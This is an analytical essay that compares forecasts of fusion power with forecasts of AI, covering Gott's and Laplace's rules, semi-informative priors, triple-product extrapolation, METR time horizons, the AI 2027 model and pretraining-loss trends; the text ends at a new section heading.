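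In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) looks back on sixty years of briefings and promises about fusion. The predicted wait for a reactor matched the age of the programmes. It was ten years when they were ten years old, twenty when they were twenty, and so on. He calls this a self-similar problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time".

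This claim is gloomier than the joke, because the wait grows by a year every year (a slope of +1) instead of staying constant (a slope of 0). Published forecasts don't fit it well. It would require a stated wait of about 70 years by 2022, when the curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted for demonstration plants gave about 18 years. Turchi may still be right about how long people should have expected to wait, even though they predicted shorter waits.

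An expected wait that grows with the time already waited is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to have longer left the longer they have already lasted. A book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that the effect can arise even when the hazard rate is constant, if that rate is unknown. Suppose that every rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely at the start. Each year without the event makes the high rates less likely, since they would probably have produced it by now. The average rate, weighted by probability, therefore falls, even though the true rate, like that of a radioactive atom, stays the same. After a long wait, the result approaches Gott's formula.

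Ord extends the argument to hazard rates that rise, which suits fusion better. Suppose the yearly chance of success has grown in proportion to the years of work, by some unknown factor. After t years without success, the chance of waiting at least s more is then approximately the square of t/(t + s). For fusion, this gives a 22 percent chance of success within ten years and 49 percent within thirty, with a median wait of 31 years. The same assumption would have given a median of 21 years in 2001. So a forecaster who believes in steady progress at an unknown pace can honestly say "about 30 years" today, and will have to name a longer wait in a decade if there is still no plant.

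We get the same squared formula if we require the average remaining wait, rather than the median, to equal the time already spent. Under Gott's rule the average is infinite, because it includes small chances of enormous waits. The claim that the "expected" wait equals the elapsed time is therefore ambiguous. For fusion, the median wait is 75 years if "expected" means the median and 31 years if it means the average.

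Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, objects to Gott's rule altogether. He accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this fact cannot be applied to a particular thing once we know its age. He says we should instead start from what we know about how long such things last, rule out durations shorter than the thing's current age, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

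Caves also offered Gott a set of bets, described in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, none having reached twice its 1999 age, so Caves would have won every bet.

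In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports that the 95 percent range held for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in May 1993, with one case still open. But Gott included leaders regardless of how long they had been in power, whereas Caves chose dogs because they were old. Fusion is a single case whose age we know, so the dogs are the closer comparison, although everybody knows roughly how long dogs live and we have no similar knowledge about fusion.

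Caves accepts Gott's rule as the best guess when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale, so the dispute over fusion depends on whether it has one. He gives the example of the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had not won the World Series for 99 years. Under Gott's rule, they had an even chance of failing for another 99. But players and managers turn over within a few years, a time scale much shorter than a century. If all thirty clubs had equal chances every year, the probability of another 99 years without a win would be 3.5 percent, and the Cubs won in 2016.

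Fusion machines are replaced far less often. Turchi compares fusion with electric rocket propulsion, which engineers also used to joke was always thirty years away. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He thinks frequent, quick tests helped because they gave engineers a measure of progress other than elapsed time, and that fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for this. If the new companies can build smaller machines and replace them every few years, Gott's rule will become a worse guide to fusion. Schedules such as ITER's also provide a time scale, although ITER's starting date has slipped by almost a year for every year that has passed.

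### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

An older approach divides the wait into trials. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. If n trials have all failed, his rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

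With one trial a year, Laplace's rule gives fusion a 1/77 chance in the next year, 12 percent over ten years and 28 percent over thirty, nearly the same as Gott's rule. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Laplace's rule becomes Gott's as the trials get shorter. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade if a trial is a decade, but 48 percent if a trial is a year. The answer shouldn't depend on the length of a trial, so they shrink that length towards zero, and the formula becomes s/(t + s), which is Gott's.

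A worse fault is that Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. Applied to fusion in 1951, it would have given even odds of a working plant within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Lyman Spitzer was more cautious, hoping for something like a prototype reactor within a decade. The rule's high starting chance also makes the answer for 2026 too high.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, repairs this for AGI. A forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, 1/N, which expresses how hard the goal looked before anyone tried. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

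1 ÷ (N + n/v).

The number v, which Davidson calls virtual successes, measures how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures reduce the chance to 1/600 if v is 0.1, but only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks the first drop is much too large and the second too small, and mostly uses v = 1, which reduces the chance to 1/150. With v = 1 and a first estimate of 1/N, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50%.

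For AGI, Davidson prefers a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as the central figure. Davidson bases this partly on a list of eleven technologies and scientific goals that research fields set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years, and acknowledges that the list is biased towards success because all eleven were achieved. With trials counted from 1956 and no AGI by the end of 2020, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while Laplace's rule gives 20 percent.

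The same formula works for fusion, with v = 1 and one trial a year:

| Assumption about fusion | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2056 | Median wait from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, known median of 30 years | 21% | 50% | 30 years |
| Gott's rule | 12% | 29% | 75 years |
| Hazard rate rising with years of work, pace unknown | 22% | 49% | 31 years |
| Laplace's rule | 12% | 28% | 76 years |
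| First-trial probability of 1/50 | 7% | 19% | 124 years |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 3% | 7% | 374 years |

Every row uses the same observation, 75 years without a plant, but the chance by 2036 still varies by a factor of about eight. Most of the variation comes from what the forecaster believed at the start. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 75 years of failure only lower the yearly chance to 1/375. A forecaster who ends up with that estimate was already pessimistic in 1951 and has learned little from the record since. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence that it would take much longer.

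Trials can also be counted in units other than years. Davidson tries two, a 1 percent increase in the total years that researchers have worked on AI and a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 percent with the first and 15 percent with the second, because both quantities were growing fast, so the period would contain many such trials.

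For fusion, the obvious alternative is to measure trials in money. This quantifies the funding defence, because years with small budgets then contain few trials. US funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, according to IFP. It was a little under $24 million in 1967 and $316 million in 1977. If each dollar is a trial, 1977 had thirteen times as many trials as 1967.

But there is more than one way to count trials from spending. Suppose that a field began with $1 million, has spent $33 billion in total, and is about to spend $33 billion more. If each dollar is a trial, the field is about to double its number of trials, and Gott's formula gives it a 50 percent chance of success. If each doubling of the total is a trial, the field has failed about fifteen times and is about to try once more, which gives 6 percent. Davidson prefers percentage increases because we are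 unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort needed. That argument is reasonable but doesn't come from the record, and accepting it changes the answer by a factor of eight.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's model, calls the model "useless" because nobody can say what a first trial is. Research isn't a series of coin tosses, but Davidson answers that the tosses are only a convenient way to spread probability over a long period. A model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gives much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades its yearly chance is within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one is left.

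We know a good deal about the steps that remain for fusion, and the model omits this. A plant takes years to build, so the model's probabilities for the next year or two are too high for anyone who can see what is under construction. Davidson concedes the same fault for AGI. These figures are starting points for a forecaster who will then look at the technology, and the AGI figures in particular are not based on any evidence about what AI systems can do.

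### Stretching new forecasts by old errors

All the methods so far ignore the dates that people named. When past dates were missed, a more natural response is to correct the next one. If past projects took twice as long as their planners said, we double the new estimate. The textbook committee could have done this, because its own members said about two years and other teams' experience suggested at least seven.

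In 1968, David Rose forecast that fusion would take 25 to 35 years. The 58 years since then are 1.9 times his midpoint of 30 years, so the stretch factor is 1.9. Richard Post's 1971 forecast of fusion in full swing by 1990 gives 2.9, if we disregard his conditions. Applying these two factors to a company that promises a plant in 2032 would put delivery between 2037 and 2043.

Neither factor is a measured error. Rose's would be 1.9 only if a plant started sending power to the grid this year. Fusion is a censored case, meaning its outcome is still unknown, so we have only a lower limit on the wait and on the factor. That limit rises every year that no plant supplies the grid. If people always say "30 years", then after t years the factor is at least t/30. Treating that limit as an estimate and multiplying a new 30-year forecast by it gives t years, which is Turchi's pattern again.

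To use censored cases correctly, statisticians ask how probable a wait at least this long would be under each hypothesis. Suppose that stretch factors follow an exponential distribution, as the lifetimes of radioactive atoms do. If their average is 2, the chance of a factor above 1.9 is 38 percent. If the average is 4, it is 62 percent, and if the average is 10, it is 82 percent. A larger average always fits better, so fusion's record is evidence against small corrections but can't rule out any large one. An upper limit has to come from finished projects, and it will depend on which ones we choose.

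Using only finished projects creates a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out failed projects and the slowest ones, which are still under way. It can also produce factors that are absurd when applied to longer forecasts, because delays don't grow in proportion to the stated wait. The 2009 forecast of ignition at the National Ignition Facility was out by a factor of at least twelve, but nobody would use that to turn a 15-year forecast for a power plant into 180 years.

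Collecting more fusion forecasts does not help much either. Rose, Post and most of the writers in Takeda and colleagues' table were forecasting much the same event, so the opening of the first plant would settle many of their forecasts on the same day. Dozens of forecasts of one event are little more useful than a single case for estimating a typical error.

### When a forecast carries no information

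We may not need to correct the stated date at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much attention it deserves:

odds that fusion is near, after the forecast = odds before × (chance of this forecast if fusion is near ÷ chance of this forecast if it is far).

Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that fusion is near, meaning within 15 years. That is odds of 1 to 4. A physicist then says that fusion is 15 years away. If physicists would say this 60 percent of the time when fusion is near and 30 percent of the time when it is far, we multiply the odds by 60/30. They double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33 percent. If physicists would say it 60 percent of the time in either case, we multiply by 60/60, and the probability stays at 20 percent.

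If the joke is literally true, physicists give the same estimate whether fusion is near or far, so a listener should ignore the date and return to the earlier 20 percent rather than drop to zero. "30 years away" would be evidence that fusion will never come only if physicists said it more often when fusion is far than when it is near. But then their forecasts would be informative, which contradicts the joke.

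The 75 years without a plant are separate evidence for "never", but how strongly they support it depends on the starting assumptions. Laplace's rule gives "never" a starting probability of zero, which no number of failures can raise. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) notes that scholars, including Laplace, recognised early on that the rule doesn't apply where background knowledge suggests that a universal law could be true. "No year will bring a fusion plant" is a law of this kind. A forecaster who takes it seriously has to give it some probability at the start, as Davidson does by assigning an initial 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

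Suppose we give "fusion never" the same 10 percent in 1951. If we otherwise thought fusion very hard, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the years of failure raise "never" only to 12 percent, because we expected a long wait anyway. If we assumed a constant hazard rate with a median of 30 years, it rises to 39 percent. If we used Laplace's rule for the remaining 90 percent, it rises to 89 percent. People who once thought fusion would be easy should therefore be the most inclined to say "never" now. Anyone who finds the early optimism foolish has less reason to be shocked by the delay or to give up on fusion.

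"Never" also needs a definition. The National Ignition Facility has already exceeded a scientific gain of 1, so the remaining doubt is whether anyone will build a working power plant that is worth paying for.

The weakest premise is that forecasters would say the same thing if fusion were near. The older forecasts, at least, were made when it was far off, since no plant followed within the next few decades. We don't know what forecasters would say if a plant were ten years away, and can only guess from other technologies. People made the same joke about electric propulsion before it arrived. Another favourite example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. But people remember such stories because they are surprising, so they don't show how often experts fail to see a technology coming.

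Growing interest in a technology might also be a sign that it is near. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* disputes Gott's assumption that people who ask when AGI will arrive are at a random moment in the wait. If the number of people asking grows exponentially until AGI arrives, a typical one asks within about one doubling time of its arrival. Fusion has also been attracting a lot of money and attention, so the same argument would put a fusion power plant closer than Gott's formula does. But US fusion funding grew thirteenfold in the ten years to 1977, and anyone who reasoned this way at that point would have been wrong by decades.

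Forecasters' stated waits for fusion have been shrinking since about 2012. We would expect this if a plant were getting closer, but also if investors had made physicists more hopeful. Hopes rose in much the same way after the tokamak result of 1969, when a plant was still at least 57 years away. The recent fall should therefore raise our probability that a plant is near only a little, and less than it would if forecasters had never been this hopeful before.

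## Extrapolating measured trends in fusion and in AI

The methods so far used elapsed time and the dates that people named. Trend extrapolation instead extends a measured quantity along its past curve to the level that the goal seems to require. The resulting date depends on four assumptions:

1. The metric tracks the goal, so a better score really means that a power plant or AGI is closer.
2. The forecaster knows what level is enough.
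3. The inputs that drove the curve, such as money or the size of machines, keep growing as before.
4. No new obstacle lies between the last measurement and the goal.

If one of these is false, the date can be wrong even though every measurement was right. It can be too late as well as too early, because inputs sometimes grow faster than expected and a goal sometimes needs less than people thought.

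### The triple product

Fusion physicists had an unusually good trend to extend. According to the plasma physicist who wrote the review for Astral Codex Ten, the best triple product doubled every 1.8 years from 1970 to 2000, growing about 100,000-fold. Extending that trend gives a commercial reactor in 2005. Five years is a little under three doublings at that pace, so by 2000 the trend was within a factor of seven of the level needed for a commercial reactor.

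Princeton's TFTR set the tokamak record in 1996, and no tokamak has beaten it since. Fusion Energy Base's *Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* attributes the earlier records to a better understanding of plasmas, better equipment and larger machines. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so confinement time rises with size, but so does cost. By the 1990s, physicists had got about as much as they could from machines the size of JET. The next step was a tokamak about twice as wide. No country was willing to pay for it alone, and the partners in ITER are still building it.

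The extrapolation wrongly assumed that the inputs would keep growing. It plotted the triple product against time, but time was a stand-in for machine size and money. Congress made matters worse by cutting fusion budgets, but even steady budgets would not have been enough, because each new record needed a more expensive machine than the last. Plotting the triple product against cost would have shown the problem earlier.

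Uncertainty about the target mattered much less. Fusion Energy Base puts the level needed for a power plant at about 5 × 10²¹ in the field's usual units. The reviewer gives the same number for a scientific gain of only 1, but Wurzel and Hsu put the level for that gain nearer 10²¹ for a tokamak at a suitable temperature. At one doubling every 1.8 years, this fivefold disagreement amounts to only about four years of progress.

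The stall may not be permanent. New superconductors make stronger magnetic fields possible, and the reviewer expects them to allow a gain of 10 in a medium-sized machine at a tenth of ITER's cost. SPARC is based on this idea. If SPARC works, anyone who extended the flat trend from 1996 will also have been wrong, by expecting too little progress.

### Why a record triple product is not a power plant

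If the trend had continued and a tokamak had reached the required triple product in 2005, it still would not have been a power plant, because the triple product, like gain, leaves out most of the engineering. The triple product isn't a reliable guide to gain either. Wurzel and Hsu contradict the reviewer's claim that it entirely determines gain.

The reason is a short calculation. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the density, multiplied by a reaction rate that depends on temperature. The rate of heat loss is proportional to density times temperature, divided by the confinement time. Dividing the first by the second gives

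fusion power ÷ heat loss ∝ triple product × (reaction rate ÷ temperature²).

The triple product works well between about 100 and 200 million degrees, where the term in brackets is nearly constant. The term falls outside that range. Longer confinement can therefore make up for low density, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for the wrong temperature.

Wurzel and Hsu give examples of how this misleads people:

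- The Princeton machine set its record at more than 40 keV, or over 460 million degrees, which is hotter than the best range. JET achieved a higher gain in 1997 with a lower triple product.
- MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes a magnetised fuel cylinder, has passed 10²¹. On a chart of records it appears level with a gain of 1. But its fuel was at 2.6 keV, about 30 million degrees, which is far too cold.
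- The National Ignition Facility's best shots have lower triple products than its first shot to ignite. Once the burn spreads, the fuel flies apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time just as the energy output rises.

They conclude that the triple product stops being useful for laser fusion after ignition, and they leave later shots off their charts of it. Fusion Energy Base notes that the laser had already reached a triple product of 1.6 × 10²² in 2017, four years before ignition, which is three times the figure it gives for a power plant.

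### How large the errors should be

Even a sound extrapolation has a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured it for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes in cost and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

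Their model has one step. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the trend, plus a random shock of typical size K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year moves the whole future path. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, the variance of the error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

In the last bracket, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m comes from error in the measured slope, which matters more the further the line is extended. Once the forecast covers a longer period than the data, the slope is the larger source of error.

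We can try this on the triple product, although Farmer and Lafond studied costs and not plasmas. Doubling every 1.8 years is growth of 0.385 a year in logarithms. They found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, with K at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate, or 0.31 here. With 30 years of data and a forecast for 2005, the variance is

0.31² × 29/27 × (5 + 25/30) ≈ 0.6.

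The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.78, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in the triple product or two years in the date. A forecaster in 2000 could have predicted 2005, give or take two years.

For 2026, the same formula predicts growth by a factor of 22,000, with a standard error of a factor of ten. Under the formula, the chance of twenty-six years without a tokamak record was less than one in ten thousand. The formula allows for random setbacks along a trend but not for the trend ending, as it did in fusion.

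Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks in trends, which they think are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. But they began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, though it means their error margins apply only when the forecaster already knows that the technology will improve. The remaining 53 were also all products that people were already buying, so none still needed a first working version.

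Measuring effort instead of time probably does little to solve this. Wright's law, for example, says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two approaches and found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts missed in the same direction by a similar amount. An effort-based forecast therefore adds little support to a time-based one that gives the same date.

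### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The most-quoted trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled programmers to do over a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

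In the first paper on the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) estimated the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record but 130.8 days since 2023. By October 2026, the recent doubling time was about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year over the whole record and by a factor of about seven a year recently.

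The acceleration surprised even people who follow the data closely. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, since its 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

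What the trend implies for AGI depends on the length of task that would be enough, and nobody knows that length. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the two doubling times give these dates:

| Task length at 50 percent success | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
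| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |

Raising the target from a month to ten years multiplies the requirement by 120 but delays the date by less than four years in either column. The choice of target matters less when exponential growth is fast, as it was for the triple product, so the forecast date depends mostly on whether the growth continues.

Farmer and Lafond's formula can be used to estimate the margin of error. METR's record covers seven years, and its long-run growth rate implies a K of about 1. For a forecast five years ahead, the standard error is then a factor of 36 in the time horizon, or nearly three years in the date when a given horizon is reached. This is only a rough guide, because DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved more slowly than time horizons have.

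A more serious question is whether the metric tracks the goal. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR warns that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work and that models do worse on messier tasks. It also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, because too few of its tasks are that long. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

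In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

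Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues against the metric using data from inside AI companies. He compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on a general capability index. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on September 1, 2026, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours from the index. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would put the horizon for real research at about 12 minutes.

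These comparisons rest on estimated horizons, which METR did not measure directly, and Naam concedes that the index may not be ideal. If he is right about the size of the gap, a factor of 33 is five doublings, which take less than two years at the recent pace, and a factor of 133 takes two and a half years. If the gap stayed the same, AI in 2029 would do on real work what the benchmark suggested for 2026 or 2027. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the table above does not describe real research at all, but four months of data from one company are not enough to show that it will.

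Other evidence also suggests that high scores overstate performance at work. *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, includes a November 2026 test of six models on the group's own tasks. None of the models, including the two that led the group's capability index, met the standard it expects of employees.

### AI 2027 and curves that reach infinity

All the dates in the table assume constant doubling times. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a timelines model that gave substantial weight to a faster curve. In that version each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, k doublings take

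10T × (1 − 0.9^k) months.

However large k becomes, the total never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized the model two months later in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was that such a curve's forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today. With a first doubling of four months and a target of one month's work, the model takes about 22 months from a starting horizon of one hour and about 35 months from one second. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only 13 months, compared with almost four years if the doubling time stayed at four months. titotal also argued that the curve did not fit METR's earlier measurements when run backwards, and that the code did not always match the written description.

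Eli Lifland, replying for the modellers, accepted some of the errors and corrected the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that if an AI can eventually do tasks of any length at least as well as people, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential never does. He and his colleagues also thought that each doubling might require fewer new skills than the last, because somebody who can manage a two-month project already has most of the skills needed for a four-month one. They thought a flawed explicit model was more useful than intuition alone.

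Lifland's argument shows that growth may eventually have to speed up, but not that it was speeding up in 2025 or that 10 percent per doubling is the right amount. METR had compared several curves on the data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve for now, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Small changes in the data would greatly change the S-curve's estimated ceiling. Fusion's triple product would also have shown no sign of slowing in 1995.

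*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's August 2025 result for GPT-5, which was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A reader pointed out that the faster curve, from *AI 2027*, reached four hours at 80 percent by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there. At the end of 2025 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours at 50 percent, and of about an hour at 80 percent if the ratio between the two was the same as for GPT-5. The faster curve had therefore risen too steeply for 2025. The long-run exponential also proved wrong a few weeks later, when the measured horizon jumped to 12 hours, more than it predicted.

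### Falling prices and rising budgets

The premise about inputs, which failed for fusion, is harder to judge for AI because using AI at a given level of performance is getting cheaper while developing the best models is getting more expensive.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which run from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 24.5-fold on another, and from 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of text at different levels of performance. Because all of these estimates describe abilities that AI already has, they are good evidence of how quickly an ability will spread once it exists, but little evidence of when a new one will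 appear. Using them to predict when AGI will arrive would be the same mistake as using the falling price of solar panels to predict when the first fusion plant will be built.

Spending on AI is the closer parallel to the size of tokamaks. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year after four more years and exceed the world's current annual output after six. Growth in spending must therefore slow within a few years, however valuable AI turns out to be.

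AI need not stall as fusion did. Companies earn money from today's models, whereas no tokamak has produced anything to sell. Researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. But part of the present trend in capability comes from budget growth that cannot last long, and anyone extending the trend into the 2030s has to say what will replace that growth.

### The biological anchors model

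In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and now at METR, tried to separate these inputs in a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model had three steps:

1. Estimate how many computing operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used biology for this. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates for training a neural network comparable to a brain.
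2. Assume that better methods halve the requirement every two to three years.
3. Estimate how much computing a developer could afford each year, with hardware prices halving about every two and a half years and the budget for the largest training run doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year was then the share of the estimates that somebody could afford by that year. The median was around 2050.

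The range of 17 orders of magnitude in the first step shows how little anyone knew about the number of operations needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that the anchors were no help because brains and computers use operations so differently that the number one needs has no bearing on the number the other needs. Later events support him at least on the lowest anchor, the figure for a human childhood. GPT-4 did not transform the world, though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, some twenty times that figure.

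The second step had a larger effect, and Cotra was too cautious there. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months). Over ten years, that reduces the requirement about 33,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it halves every two and a half years. Their estimate covers language models, which may have improved faster than the AI systems Cotra had to go by in 2020.

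In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that a lower level would be enough, since an AI that could automate AI research might bring about the rest, and that such an AI might not need to train on very long tasks. Both changes concerned the goal and the level, and better data on computing would not have led her to either.

Cotra's forecast and the triple-product forecast for 2005 were both wrong about how fast inputs would grow. Fusion's inputs stopped growing when the next machine became too expensive, while Cotra's forecast, though careful, underestimated how quickly AI spending would grow and methods would improve.

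### Breaks in both directions

Some trends in AI have broken upwards within the last few years, at about the time that people began to rely on them:

| Quantity | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best triple product in a tokamak | Doubled every 1.8 years | No record since 1996 |
| Time horizon of the best AI model | Doubled about every 7 months | Doubled about every 4 months from 2023 |
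| Best score on Epoch AI's capability index | Steady growth | About twice as fast from 2024 |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year from February 2026 |

The capability index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around the time of the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers had by then begun to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for right answers. Progress sped up on three of the four metrics Epoch AI examined. It did not speed up on the fourth, which uses tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The acceleration may therefore partly reflect what developers chose to train for.

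A field can also seem to accelerate more often than any single company in it did. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series of notes on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by company. The pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company was in the lead after its own acceleration, so the whole field seems to have sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic adopted the same method as OpenAI a year later, and there is no reason to expect a third doubling of the pace.

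The break in pretraining loss is the most recent and the steepest. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February. Other ways of fitting the lines give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss at Anthropic also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

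Loss has the same weakness as the triple product. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss predicts a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster extrapolating from loss would have concluded that AI had stalled, although it improved greatly over that period.

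The mismatch has now reversed, because loss is falling much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which affects the indices but not the loss. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little text to test on.

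gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plainer explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow period and the fast one belong together, and the best guide to the future is their average, which is roughly 0.04 a year. Over the next two years, the recent pace would lower the loss by about 0.31, the average pace by 0.09, and the old pace by 0.04. All three forecasts come from the same 13 models, and the choice between them depends on why the line bent.

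## The record of AI timeline forecasts

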